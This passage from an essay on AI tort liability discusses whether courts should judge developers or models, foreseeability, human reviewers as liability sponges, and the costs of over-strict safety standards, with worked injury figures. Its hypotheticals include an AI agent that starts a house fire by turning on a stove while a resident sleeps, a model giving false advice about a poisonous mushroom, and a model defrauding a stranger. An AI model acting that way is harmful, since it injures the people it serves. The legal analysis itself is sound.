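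### Judging the developer instead

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made up the answer, it looks negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, trusting that database may have been reasonable. The person who ate the mushroom is just as sick in either case, and the developer who supplied the database shouldn't escape liability because the model was careful.

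Another reason to judge developers is that it can be hard to decide what to compare an AI system with. Courts can compare a self-driving car with human drivers, but Ramakrishnan asks what they should compare with a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down. No human job is quite the same. Comparing the assistant with other AI systems is also difficult, because a court would have to decide whether to include only those with the same design, the same computing power or the same task.

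Ramakrishnan's proposal still draws on human conduct. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, such as defrauding a stranger, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful. Using serious human wrongdoing as a warning sign seems more practical than comparing every decision with what an average person would do.

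Developers may answer that nobody could have foreseen what their system did, but Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that much of this unpredictability comes from their own choice to give up understanding and control for performance. In one of Abungu's examples, an AI agent that controls a home turns on the stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Abungu argues that courts should treat physical injury from a malfunctioning agent as foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this particular fire.

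The change would mainly affect whether the developer owed the resident a duty of care. The resident would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury directly enough. The argument slightly overstates how much choice developers have, since perhaps nobody knows how to build an equally capable system that people can fully understand. But developers can still choose where to release a system they don't understand and whether to connect it to a stove.

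Courts can also judge the people who use AI, but an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology warns that human overseers could become a "liability sponge" for defects in the system. A system that makes 100 million decisions a day would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten seconds on each decision. If a company hires only 100 reviewers, it would be unfair to blame one of them for missing a mistake that only the developer could realistically have prevented.

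These proposals partly reflect a disagreement about how much tort law needs to change. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) thinks traditional tort doctrines are flexible enough to deal with AI, as they were with earlier inventions. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) favor different rules for different uses and harms, including negligence, strict liability and new legislation. A single human benchmark for everything from cars to chatbots would not fit easily with either view.

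When the developer is the one judged, Ramakrishnan warns, the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings can become evidence against them. This is a serious drawback because society currently relies on these companies to discover such risks. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that lawsuits after the harm are not enough, and that government or independent experts must also check in advance how developers investigate and reduce risks.

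### What a stricter standard costs

Rane treats the limits that apply to people as a minimum for machines, and there are several reasons to require more of a highly capable agent. But a standard can be too strict. Suppose people doing some job injure 1,000 others a year. An AI available now would injure 600, and in three years a better version will injure 200. A regulator that insists on a fivefold improvement has to wait for the better version, and over those three years 1,200 more people will be injured than if it had allowed the first one.

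Those 1,200 people are hard to identify, because someone injured by a tired worker rarely knows that a safer machine existed but had not yet been approved. Someone injured by an AI knows whom to sue. Officials and companies therefore hear more about the harm a machine causes than about the harm it would have prevented.

Using human conduct as a limit can also prevent an AI from helping people as much as it could. A rule that an AI must do no more harm than typical doctors allows it to do far better, but an AI restricted to what typical doctors do can't improve much on them. Suppose doctors miss 20 of every 100 tumors and a program could miss only 5. A program that imitated the doctors would miss 20, so 15 patients would lose the chance of earlier treatment. Choosing among several doctors' opinions might catch some of these tumors, but not those that no doctor would have seen.

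These costs are a strong argument against demanding perfection from a system whose failures are independent and limited in size. The argument weakens if copies of the system can fail together. Suppose the AI that injures 600 people a year also has a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that injures 50,000. That raises its expected annual injuries by 500, to 1,100, and makes waiting for the better version safer if that version has no such flaw. The decision then depends on the 1% estimate, which three years of use would do little to improve, because the shared failure has a 97% chance of not occurring in that time.
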